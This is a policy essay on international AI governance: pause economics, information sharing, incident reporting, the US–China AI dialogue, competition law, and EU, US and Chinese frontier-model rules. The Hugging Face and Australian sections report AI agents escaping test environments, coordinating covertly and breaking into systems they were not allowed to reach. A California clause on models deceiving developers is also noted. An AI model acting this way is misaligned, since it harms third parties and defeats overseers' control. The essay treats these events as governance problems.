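The first game suggests a large gain from agreement. Moving from mutual racing to mutual care is worth 2 to each player, so the agreement is worthwhile if each gives up less than that to secure it, though these numbers are invented. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A pause that removed all of that risk would be worth making if it gave up less than 15 per cent of the value of a good outcome. But 15 per cent is an assumption, and few people expect a pause to remove all the risk.

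Delay also does great harm, and Amodei describes that harm more vividly than most opponents of regulation do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, as he believes, a great many people would die for each year of delay. Somebody who thinks catastrophe unlikely will give those deaths more weight than a speculative disaster, and may add that a regime with the power to stop research could itself do harm.

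An advocate can reply that extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. That is a strong point if the probabilities are anywhere near those in the models, though it would justify almost any delay if nobody had to defend the probabilities. A better reply is that the benefits lost depend on what states agree to. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed a narrow ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, a way for states to verify commitments, and common tests with a system for reporting serious incidents. Altman also asked for common standards and rapid incident reports. Reporting incidents delays no cures, and a ban on AI-designed biological weapons would barely restrict honest laboratories, so these agreements would be worth having even if catastrophe were quite unlikely. Waiting two or three months between models would delay more benefits, so justifying it requires a somewhat higher estimate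 of the danger. Justifying the slowdown of many years that Lifland wants requires a high estimate, along with some confidence that researchers would use the time to make AI safe.

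## Sharing information: what to share, with whom, and what to withhold

Accident reporting is the easiest kind of openness to request because it doesn't delay anyone's research. Proposals for an AI framework usually go further and would have states share "advances" or "information" in general. These terms cover at least five different things, and a sensible government might publish some of them and guard others closely.

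### Five kinds of information

| Information | Who gains | How somebody could misuse it | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research: methods that make models more able | Every developer, especially those behind | A rival catches up, or a malicious group builds something it otherwise couldn't | Rarely, at the frontier |
| Safety methods: ways to make models reliable or block misuse | Every developer, and anyone a badly made model could hurt | Some methods also make models more useful, and details of filters help people evade them | Mostly |
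| Evaluation results: what tests found | Regulators, customers, other testers | Rivals learn how close they are, and criminals learn which model to use | Summaries, but not the test questions |
| Incident reports: what went wrong | Whoever might be hit next | Attackers copy the technique, or a government uses the report to assign blame | Yes, if the first report is brief |
| New vulnerabilities: unrepaired flaws in software or cryptography | Whoever has to repair them | Anyone can attack before the repair | Only along with a remedy |

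The categories overlap a little. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, began partly as safety research. It then helped turn text predictors into chatbots that people would pay for. Sharing evaluation results poses a different problem. In some of the race models, rivals took more risks when they knew how close they were, and they could learn this from a table of test scores.

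### When openness helps and when it hurts

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, treats openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals as separate questions. Bostrom expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. More people can use an idea without using it up, so secrecy wastes some of its value.

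Openness causes trouble later, when very powerful AI is close. A leading developer can work slowly and carefully only while its lead lasts. Suppose the safety work takes six months and the leader is eight months ahead. It can do the work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts its lead to three months, it has to skip half the work or lose. Bostrom therefore favoured openness about safety measures and goals, but worried about sharing source code, science and possibly capabilities.

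But openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise the technology, and it speeds up progress, which matters most to people alive today. Bostrom therefore thought the case for openness might depend on whether one wants to help the present generation or gives future generations equal weight. The argument for secrecy also assumes that the leading developer would use its lead to work on safety. If it would use only a few weeks of an eight-month lead for this, secrecy would mostly protect its market share.

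Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked a narrower question in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020): when does publishing a discovery help attackers more than defenders? Their answer depends on several factors:

- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- whether they are able to understand it and use it
- how much effort defenders would put into finding a solution
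- whether an effective solution exists
- how easily the solution can spread to everybody who needs it

Once a vendor knows about an ordinary software bug, it can write a patch and send it to millions of computers. Computer security researchers have therefore come to favour disclosing bugs, usually after giving the vendor some time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against drawing the same conclusion, because many misuses of AI can't be patched. For example, if a published method lets scammers imitate anyone's voice, there is no update that would stop people from being fooled over the phone.

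Neither analysis settles what hostile governments could do together. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined this question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They considered whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. Research on verification and shared protocols looked the most suitable. This makes sense, since neither side would trust a verification tool that the other had built alone, and a protocol for running a test safely need not reveal much about either side's model. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon reveals some of what a person would need to know to make one.

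The Cold War offers a precedent for sharing a safety method in outline only. In the 1960s American officials described the general idea of the coded locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authority, but did not share the designs. They wanted the Soviet Union to adopt such locks too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have threatened American cities.

### Reporting an incident, step by step

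Sweden learned of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 from radiation alarms at one of its own power stations. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires a government to notify affected countries "forthwith" of a nuclear accident that may spread radiation across borders. States setting up a similar system for AI would have to settle six matters.

The first question is what to report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, proposed in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) to separate incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. China is not a member, and no global definition exists. A definition that requires harm excludes near misses. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, counts loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive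 their developers to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The World Health Organization's rules on disease instead require governments to ask four questions about an outbreak: is its impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, could it spread internationally, and could it lead other countries to restrict travel or trade? If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the organisation within 24 hours of making the assessment. A government must therefore report an unusual illness that could spread internationally, even if it has hurt few people.

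Governments also need a severity scale, so that an urgent alert tells them how serious an incident is. The scale for nuclear incidents runs from 1 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. AI probably needs two scales, one for damage and one for loss of control. An agent that escapes from its test environment but causes no damage would score low for damage and high for loss of control.

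Both developers and victims should be able to report incidents. Developers hold the logs, but a victim may notice an intrusion first, without knowing that the intruder is an AI system, so somebody has to match the two accounts. Developers also have reasons to keep quiet. The United States addresses a similar problem in aviation by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect pilots' reports of unsafe events and remove their names. A pilot who promptly reports an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a penalty.

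Reports would go to a national contact point, which would pass a short version to its counterparts abroad. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a useful guide for setting deadlines. Developers who sign it must send a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement, so a developer that monitors its agents badly has a later deadline.

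The step proposals most often omit is the recipient's response. At a minimum, the recipient should confirm receipt, warn whoever is exposed, look for the same pattern in its own country and tell the sender what it finds. Later it should publish what others can learn, without details that would help somebody repeat the attack.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a fair test of such a system. According to the UN's scientific panel, as summarised by the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, coordinated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and hacked Hugging Face. The panel published its account as the General Assembly opened in September.

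On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed another such event, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI dates this to an internal training and evaluation exercise in June and has found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The Australian public therefore learned of it about three months later.

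The attack on Hugging Face would not count under a definition based on injury, since it hurt nobody. California's deception clause might cover it, though lawyers could dispute whether a test that went wrong still counts as one. The European code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits better, but European duties apply to models that developers put on the European market, and it isn't clear that they cover an experiment inside an American company. The health organisation's questions fit best, because two of them would be answered yes: the attack was unexpected, and it could have crossed a border.

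A report on the Australian breach in June might also have alerted Hugging Face before July. But OpenAI would have had to notice the breach at the time, which no reporting rule can guarantee, and someone in Canberra or Washington would have had to see why an intrusion into health statistics mattered to a company that hosts AI models. The second condition is a good argument for sending reports to people who understand the technology.

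US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a group of agents, was to blame for the Hugging Face incident, and that the labs could slow down whenever they liked, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報. He had just spent the weekend discussing with China what to do when such an incident involves two countries.

### The US–China channel and dialogue

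The American and Chinese governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024. They then went more than two years without another, as Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which treated the 2024 talks mainly as a matter of national security. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks once did.

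Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent wanted the talks to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while China wanted technical rather than political discussions, Quartz reported in July. The first session took place in September during a round of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, agreed there on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline. Bessent said he hoped for a common understanding of risks including runaway agents and non-state hackers.

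Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) gives the two statements together, and they are nearly identical:

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
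| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both countries had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text used "AI". The difference matters if someone has to decide whether an incident with a fairly ordinary system is covered. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, which *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026) treats as separate.

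In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that Trump also said, when he agreed to the alert system in September, that he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. China's public summary didn't include Bessent's work areas, according to EconoTimes.

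Most of the details the channel needs to work remain undefined. Berkowitz pointed out in September that nobody knew which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, EconoTimes could still find no public statement of who would staff it or what should follow an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria a technical accident could look like an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of Brookings, who suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

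Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a power company in Guangdong, and the Chinese authorities see an intrusion from American servers. The US government calls to explain that an experimental agent has escaped, but it would say the same if its own spies were responsible. The call can reassure the Chinese government only if some of the explanation can be checked. For example, the company could hand over logs or shut the agent down at an agreed time. The September statements include no such means of verification. Even without one, a hotline is better than silence, since a warning gives engineers in Guangdong a chance to disconnect their systems while the governments still disagree about the cause.

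Staffing is also difficult. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals. Officials with authority often can't evaluate a frontier model (Bessent's Treasury, for example, is not known for testing neural networks), and the people who can often have no power to make decisions.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should improve communication on AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. But the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither a round of the dialogue nor the channel. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced afterwards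 that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports no working session on incidents.

*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri published in Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced a session since. Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Abiri argues that incident alerts work only after something has gone wrong, and that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

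### The cryptography statement

An alert about an escaped agent is easy to justify because the affected country needs to defend itself, but it is much harder to justify an alert about a newly found weakness that affects every country. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They informed the US government first, and published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* on 5 December 2026. The statement doesn't identify the algorithms or describe the methods. It says that there is no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected.

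*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), from the news site The Record, reports that the United States briefed the British cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms in current use.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors mostly favour keeping the methods secret for now. The newer standards offer a solution, but they spread slowly because banks, ministries and hardware makers have to replace old systems one by one. Until they finish, a published method would help attackers more than defenders. Independent discovery is the factor that favours publishing. If two companies found weaknesses separately, a third may do so soon, especially as others now know from the announcement that there is something to look for. Secrecy has probably delayed further discoveries by months rather than years.

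The texts that leaders signed in the autumn would not have required the companies to inform any state. The Call for Control asks governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and the US–China channel is also for incidents, but no system misbehaved here and nobody suffered any harm. The Paris Declaration's public repository is for findings that aren't sensitive. A global framework would need a separate rule for vulnerabilities, and each of the obvious rules has a problem.

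A duty to tell every state would give the method to nearly 200 governments, many of which have intelligence services with archives of intercepted messages that they can't yet read. Limiting the duty to states with exposed systems wouldn't shorten the list, since every country uses the internet. Limiting it to states able to check the mathematics and organise a repair would leave only a few, including both the United States and China. Washington would probably not agree to this, though it would be logical. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, and Western analysts suspect that Chinese spies read the reports. The American government has its own procedure for deciding when to keep a flaw secret and use it.

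The most workable rule would be to warn every state without disclosing the method to any of them. All states would receive the same warning on the same day, naming the affected systems and the date by which to replace them. A company could prove that its discovery was real, without showing how it worked, by breaking a test message set by an independent body. This would not be perfectly fair, because the developer's home government would probably still learn more than the rest, but a health ministry in Nairobi would know what to replace as early as a British one would.

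### Competition law

Anthropic and OpenAI could issue a joint statement on cryptography with little legal risk, but they would have to be more careful with one on when to train their next models. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two companies don't break this law if each decides on its own to slow down, but they may break it if they promise each other to do so.

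Good intentions are a poor defence in competition law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would make buildings unsafe, but the court held that competitors can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. That was an agreement to hold back a technology, although one that made cars cleaner.

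On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The claim looks weak on the public evidence, because American law protects companies that campaign together for new legislation, and similar statements don't by themselves prove an agreement. But fear of even a weak lawsuit can lead a company's lawyers to cancel a useful meeting.

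Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman thought that safety work didn't have to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to competition experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The American competition authorities issued similar guidance in 2014, when they said that properly designed sharing of information about cyberthreats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs such as the chatbot subscribers from suing, whereas an exemption passed by Congress could.

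The five kinds of information carry different legal risks. Companies can usually share a vulnerability or a method for catching deceptive models, since neither affects prices or output. Sharing release dates, training schedules and planned computing power is much riskier, but companies would need to discuss these to slow down together. A mandatory reporting system avoids some of the problem, because if each company reports incidents to a government body and that body warns the others, the companies don't need an agreement with one another.

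### Shared scientific assessment

Governments also need to agree on what the evidence means. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated experts to its advisory panel. The report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on ways to manage those risks, but it doesn't recommend policies. The field changed so much within a year that shorter updates began to appear between editions.

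The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader mandate, which covers opportunities and social effects as well as risks but excludes military uses. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. They are to produce a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and can issue shorter briefs, such as the one on AI agents that described the Hugging Face attack.

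The two bodies overlap, and Bengio's report has a narrower subject and an earlier start. The UN panel has a political advantage, because a government that wasn't at Bletchley may find it easier to accept findings from scientists whom the General Assembly appointed. The American vote weakens that advantage, since the United States is the country whose agreement matters most.

Neither body can make a company hand over its data. Both depend on published research, what developers choose to disclose and what outsiders can test. They can explain an AI agent's escape to 193 governments only after somebody has reported it, so they can't find out about an escape that the developer keeps secret.

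## Bringing national rules closer together

A developer that would rather hide an escaped agent has to report it only if some country's law requires it. National laws on frontier models differ considerably in which models they cover, which tests they require and which officials receive the results. Governments can narrow these differences in three ways, which require very different levels of agreement.

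### Three forms of convergence

Harmonisation means countries adopt the same rule. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from rich countries, agreed that international banks should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee had no legal power, but more than 100 countries eventually wrote the standard into their own rules. A bank in Tokyo could no longer undercut one in New York by holding less capital.

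With mutual recognition, countries keep their own rules but accept one another's approvals, including any made by mistake. The American and European aviation authorities rely on much of each other's work when they certify aircraft. The European agency had relied heavily on American checks of the Boeing 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. After the crashes, it insisted on its own review and test flights, and didn't let the plane fly again until January 2021.

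Interoperability takes the least agreement, because each authority still makes its own decision but uses the same documents or tests. In 2000 drug regulators and companies from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on a common application format for new medicines. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the fifth is for local paperwork. A company writes up its trials once, and the regulators can still disagree about whether to approve the drug. In 2017 China's regulator joined the body that maintains the format, so political rivalry doesn't rule out a shared format.

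### How rules converge

Treaties have done the least for frontier AI so far, since the only binding one isn't in force and contains little about frontier models. Technical standards have done slightly more. Committees of engineers write these standards, which are voluntary until a law or a large customer requires them. World Trade Organization rules oblige members, including China, to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. The first international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and Anthropic is certified under it. Certification is evidence that the company has a process for handling risks, but not that any particular model is safe.

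Legislators also copy one another. New York's governor signed a law on frontier models in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amended version takes its main definitions almost word for word from California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two, also lists what New York gave up:

- a yearly independent audit
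- a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- special protection for whistleblowers
- maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, which fell to $1 million and $3 million

New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and lowered its threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. But companies gained a fairly uniform set of rules mainly because New York, the stricter state, relaxed other requirements.

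Market pressure can spread rules from one country to another without any agreement. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, used the term "Brussels effect" for the way this happens with European rules. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it may follow them everywhere because one product is cheaper to make than two. Bradford's conditions for this are a large market, a capable regulator, strict rules, customers who can't easily move away, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions.

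No developer wants to pay for a second training run just for Europe, but switching off a feature for European users or launching later there costs very little. Google opened its Bard chatbot to Europeans in July 2023, nearly four months after Americans and Britons got access, because of questions from the Irish data-protection authority. Europe therefore probably has the most influence over how developers test and secure a model before release, and the least over which features they offer elsewhere.

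The companies' documents provide some evidence for this. Anthropic uses a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's law and "other regulatory requirements". The framework covers harmful manipulation, which is one of the four main risks in the European code but isn't a category in California's law or among the thresholds in Anthropic's voluntary policy. The most likely reason for including it is the European code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also drew mainly on the European code and only secondarily on California's law when it wrote a sample document for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (METR, 2025). It is harder to tell whether the code has changed the models themselves.

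Some fear a race to the bottom, in which each government loosens its rules to attract companies and the others follow, until all of them have weaker rules than any of them wanted. Whether governments face pressure to tighten or loosen a rule depends largely on what it applies to. A company that wants European customers has to follow Europe's rules on products sold there even if it moves to Dubai, but it can escape rules on how it trains models or uses them internally by doing that work elsewhere. Frontier models can be dangerous during both training and internal use, so the Brussels effect is weakest where common rules would be especially useful.

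### The rules in Europe

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by signing and following the Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused.

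These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also reports a complaint by three campaign groups that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

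In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed parts of the EU AI Act but left enforcement against frontier developers on schedule. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the policy scholar Philip Haynes, explains that the Omnibus delays some requirements, simplifies others for smaller organisations and adds restrictions on intimate deepfakes. The main delay postpones requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mostly give the EU more time.

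### The rules in the United States

American federal policy changed faster and less openly. The executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models perform well enough on it to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order sets no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

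The order expressly prohibits using its framework to create a mandatory licence. The legal forum Just Security argued that courts would quickly block such a licence anyway unless a statute authorised it. The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that a voluntary system could have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

By June the administration was no longer relying on companies to cooperate voluntarily. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the left-leaning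 Center for American Progress calls this arrangement licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches the same conclusion.

The agencies reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August, but the administration didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

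California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They require developers to publish their safety plans and test summaries, but neither state can block a model's release on the grounds that it is dangerous. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks one day, and that addressing those risks may require another law.

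Congress has passed nothing comparable. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Three stronger proposals were on the table by December, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

- The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive.
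- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would turn the administration's current practice into law.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

All three would leave stronger state laws in place, though the White House urged Congress in March to override state AI laws. A White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

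### The rules in China

China has had a form of licensing since August 2023, though mainly to control content. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion must assess the service's security and file it with the internet regulator. Officials check the service before they accept the filing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes this as a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may tell them.

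A national standard for this test requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set it should answer. Since September 2025, Chinese services have also had to label AI-generated material, both visibly and in the file's metadata. A government framework from the same month discusses weapons knowledge and loss of control over AI, but is only guidance.

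| | European Union | US federal government | California and New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | General-purpose models with systemic risk | "Covered frontier models" | Frontier models, with most duties on large developers | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion |
| Trigger | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Cyber ability above a classified threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Offering the service in mainland China |
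| Testing | By the developer; the Commission can demand access | By the government, before release | By the developer, which publishes summaries | By the developer, with official checks |
| Reporting | Model report; incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | Unpublished | Safety plan and release report; incidents within 15 days (California) or 72 hours (New York), or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Filing before launch; incidents under general cybersecurity rules |
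| Penalties | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the order; export controls in practice | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Suspension or blocking of the service; fines under other laws |
| Status, December 2026 | Enforceable since August | In use, without published rules | California's in force; New York's starts in January | In force |

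What triggers a rule matters as much as the duties it imposes. In a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run would pass the European threshold after 29 days and the Californian one after 289. European law would presume systemic risk in a model that took three months to train there, while California's frontier law wouldn't apply to it. A small model built for hacking might pass the federal cyber threshold without coming near either of the others. A modest chatbot in Shanghai could need a filing even though no Western rule for frontier models would cover it.

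Still, the three systems had more in common by late 2026 than two years earlier, because authorities in the EU, the US and China could all demand to examine a powerful model. Hardly any of this came from negotiation. The US changed course after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, which suggests that shared alarm can also bring rules closer together.

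### One model in three markets

Consider an American developer with revenue of $2 billion and a new model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. It wants to launch the model in Paris, San Francisco, New York and Shanghai in early 2027. This is hypothetical, as the leading American labs don't offer their models in mainland China. The company would have to do roughly the following:

1. Notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, possibly months before training ends.
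2. Test the model for help with weapons and cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, usually with outside evaluators, and send the European AI Office a safety framework and a model report.
3. Give American agencies up to 30 days of access, which is voluntary on paper.
4. Publish a safety framework and a release report for the two American states, send them regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and file a disclosure statement and pay a fee in New York.
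5. Publish a summary of the training data for Europe, along with a copyright policy.
6. Test the Chinese service against the national standard, file it, and label its output.

Companies could do much of the work for Europe, California and New York once, because a model that can help someone make a virus more dangerous can do so anywhere. One framework can serve several regulators, as Anthropic's does, and one outside audit might satisfy both the European code and the White House. The reporting deadlines differ but don't conflict, because a company that reports a serious cyber breach within New York's 72 hours also meets Europe's five-day limit and California's 15-day limit.

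Some American state laws allow for interoperability with federal rules. Developers can meet New York's duty to report incidents by complying with a federal rule that New York's regulator considers substantially equivalent, as long as they send the state a copy. California has a similar arrangement.

A developer offering an AI service in both Shanghai and Paris would have to test it separately for China, because the Shanghai service would have to refuse political questions that the Paris service could answer. The developer could meet both sets of requirements by selling different versions. But regulators would then learn little about the Paris version from a test of the Shanghai one, so neither regulator could simply accept the other's result.

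Secrecy could cause a conflict between national rules. The Commission can demand access to the model. The American government's benchmark is classified, and its framework may restrict what developers share with foreign governments. If it does, the developer couldn't give the Commission the best evidence about the model's cyber abilities and would have to run a second, unclassified set of tests. Chinese inspectors can also require companies to explain their training data and algorithms, and the American government would probably not welcome an American company giving them that information about a frontier model.

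### The network's joint tests

A government can safely rely on another's test only if it would have got much the same result itself. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has been studying how governments can get such consistent results. Ten members, including the United States and the European Union but not China, founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has since narrowed its work to the science of evaluation, as the UK AI Security Institute explains in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

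| Exercise | Models | Languages | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Several | General knowledge, invented facts, language ability |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Safeguards against harmful requests, with a separate cyber strand |
| July 2025 | Open and closed models, unnamed | 9 | Agents: data leaks and fraud, with a separate cyber strand |

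In a November 2024 pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes tested the same model on two platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, and found that small changes in method had large effects on the results.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the multilingual part of the second exercise. The full set had 699 questions in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, meaning tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Members translated the questions from English into up to nine other languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Singapore's institute ran all the tests, while Japan and Australia repeated those in Japanese and Mandarin. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and native speakers checked its verdicts.

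Human evaluators judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly below those in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 per cent of them. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. In the privacy category, however, results were worse in English than in other languages.

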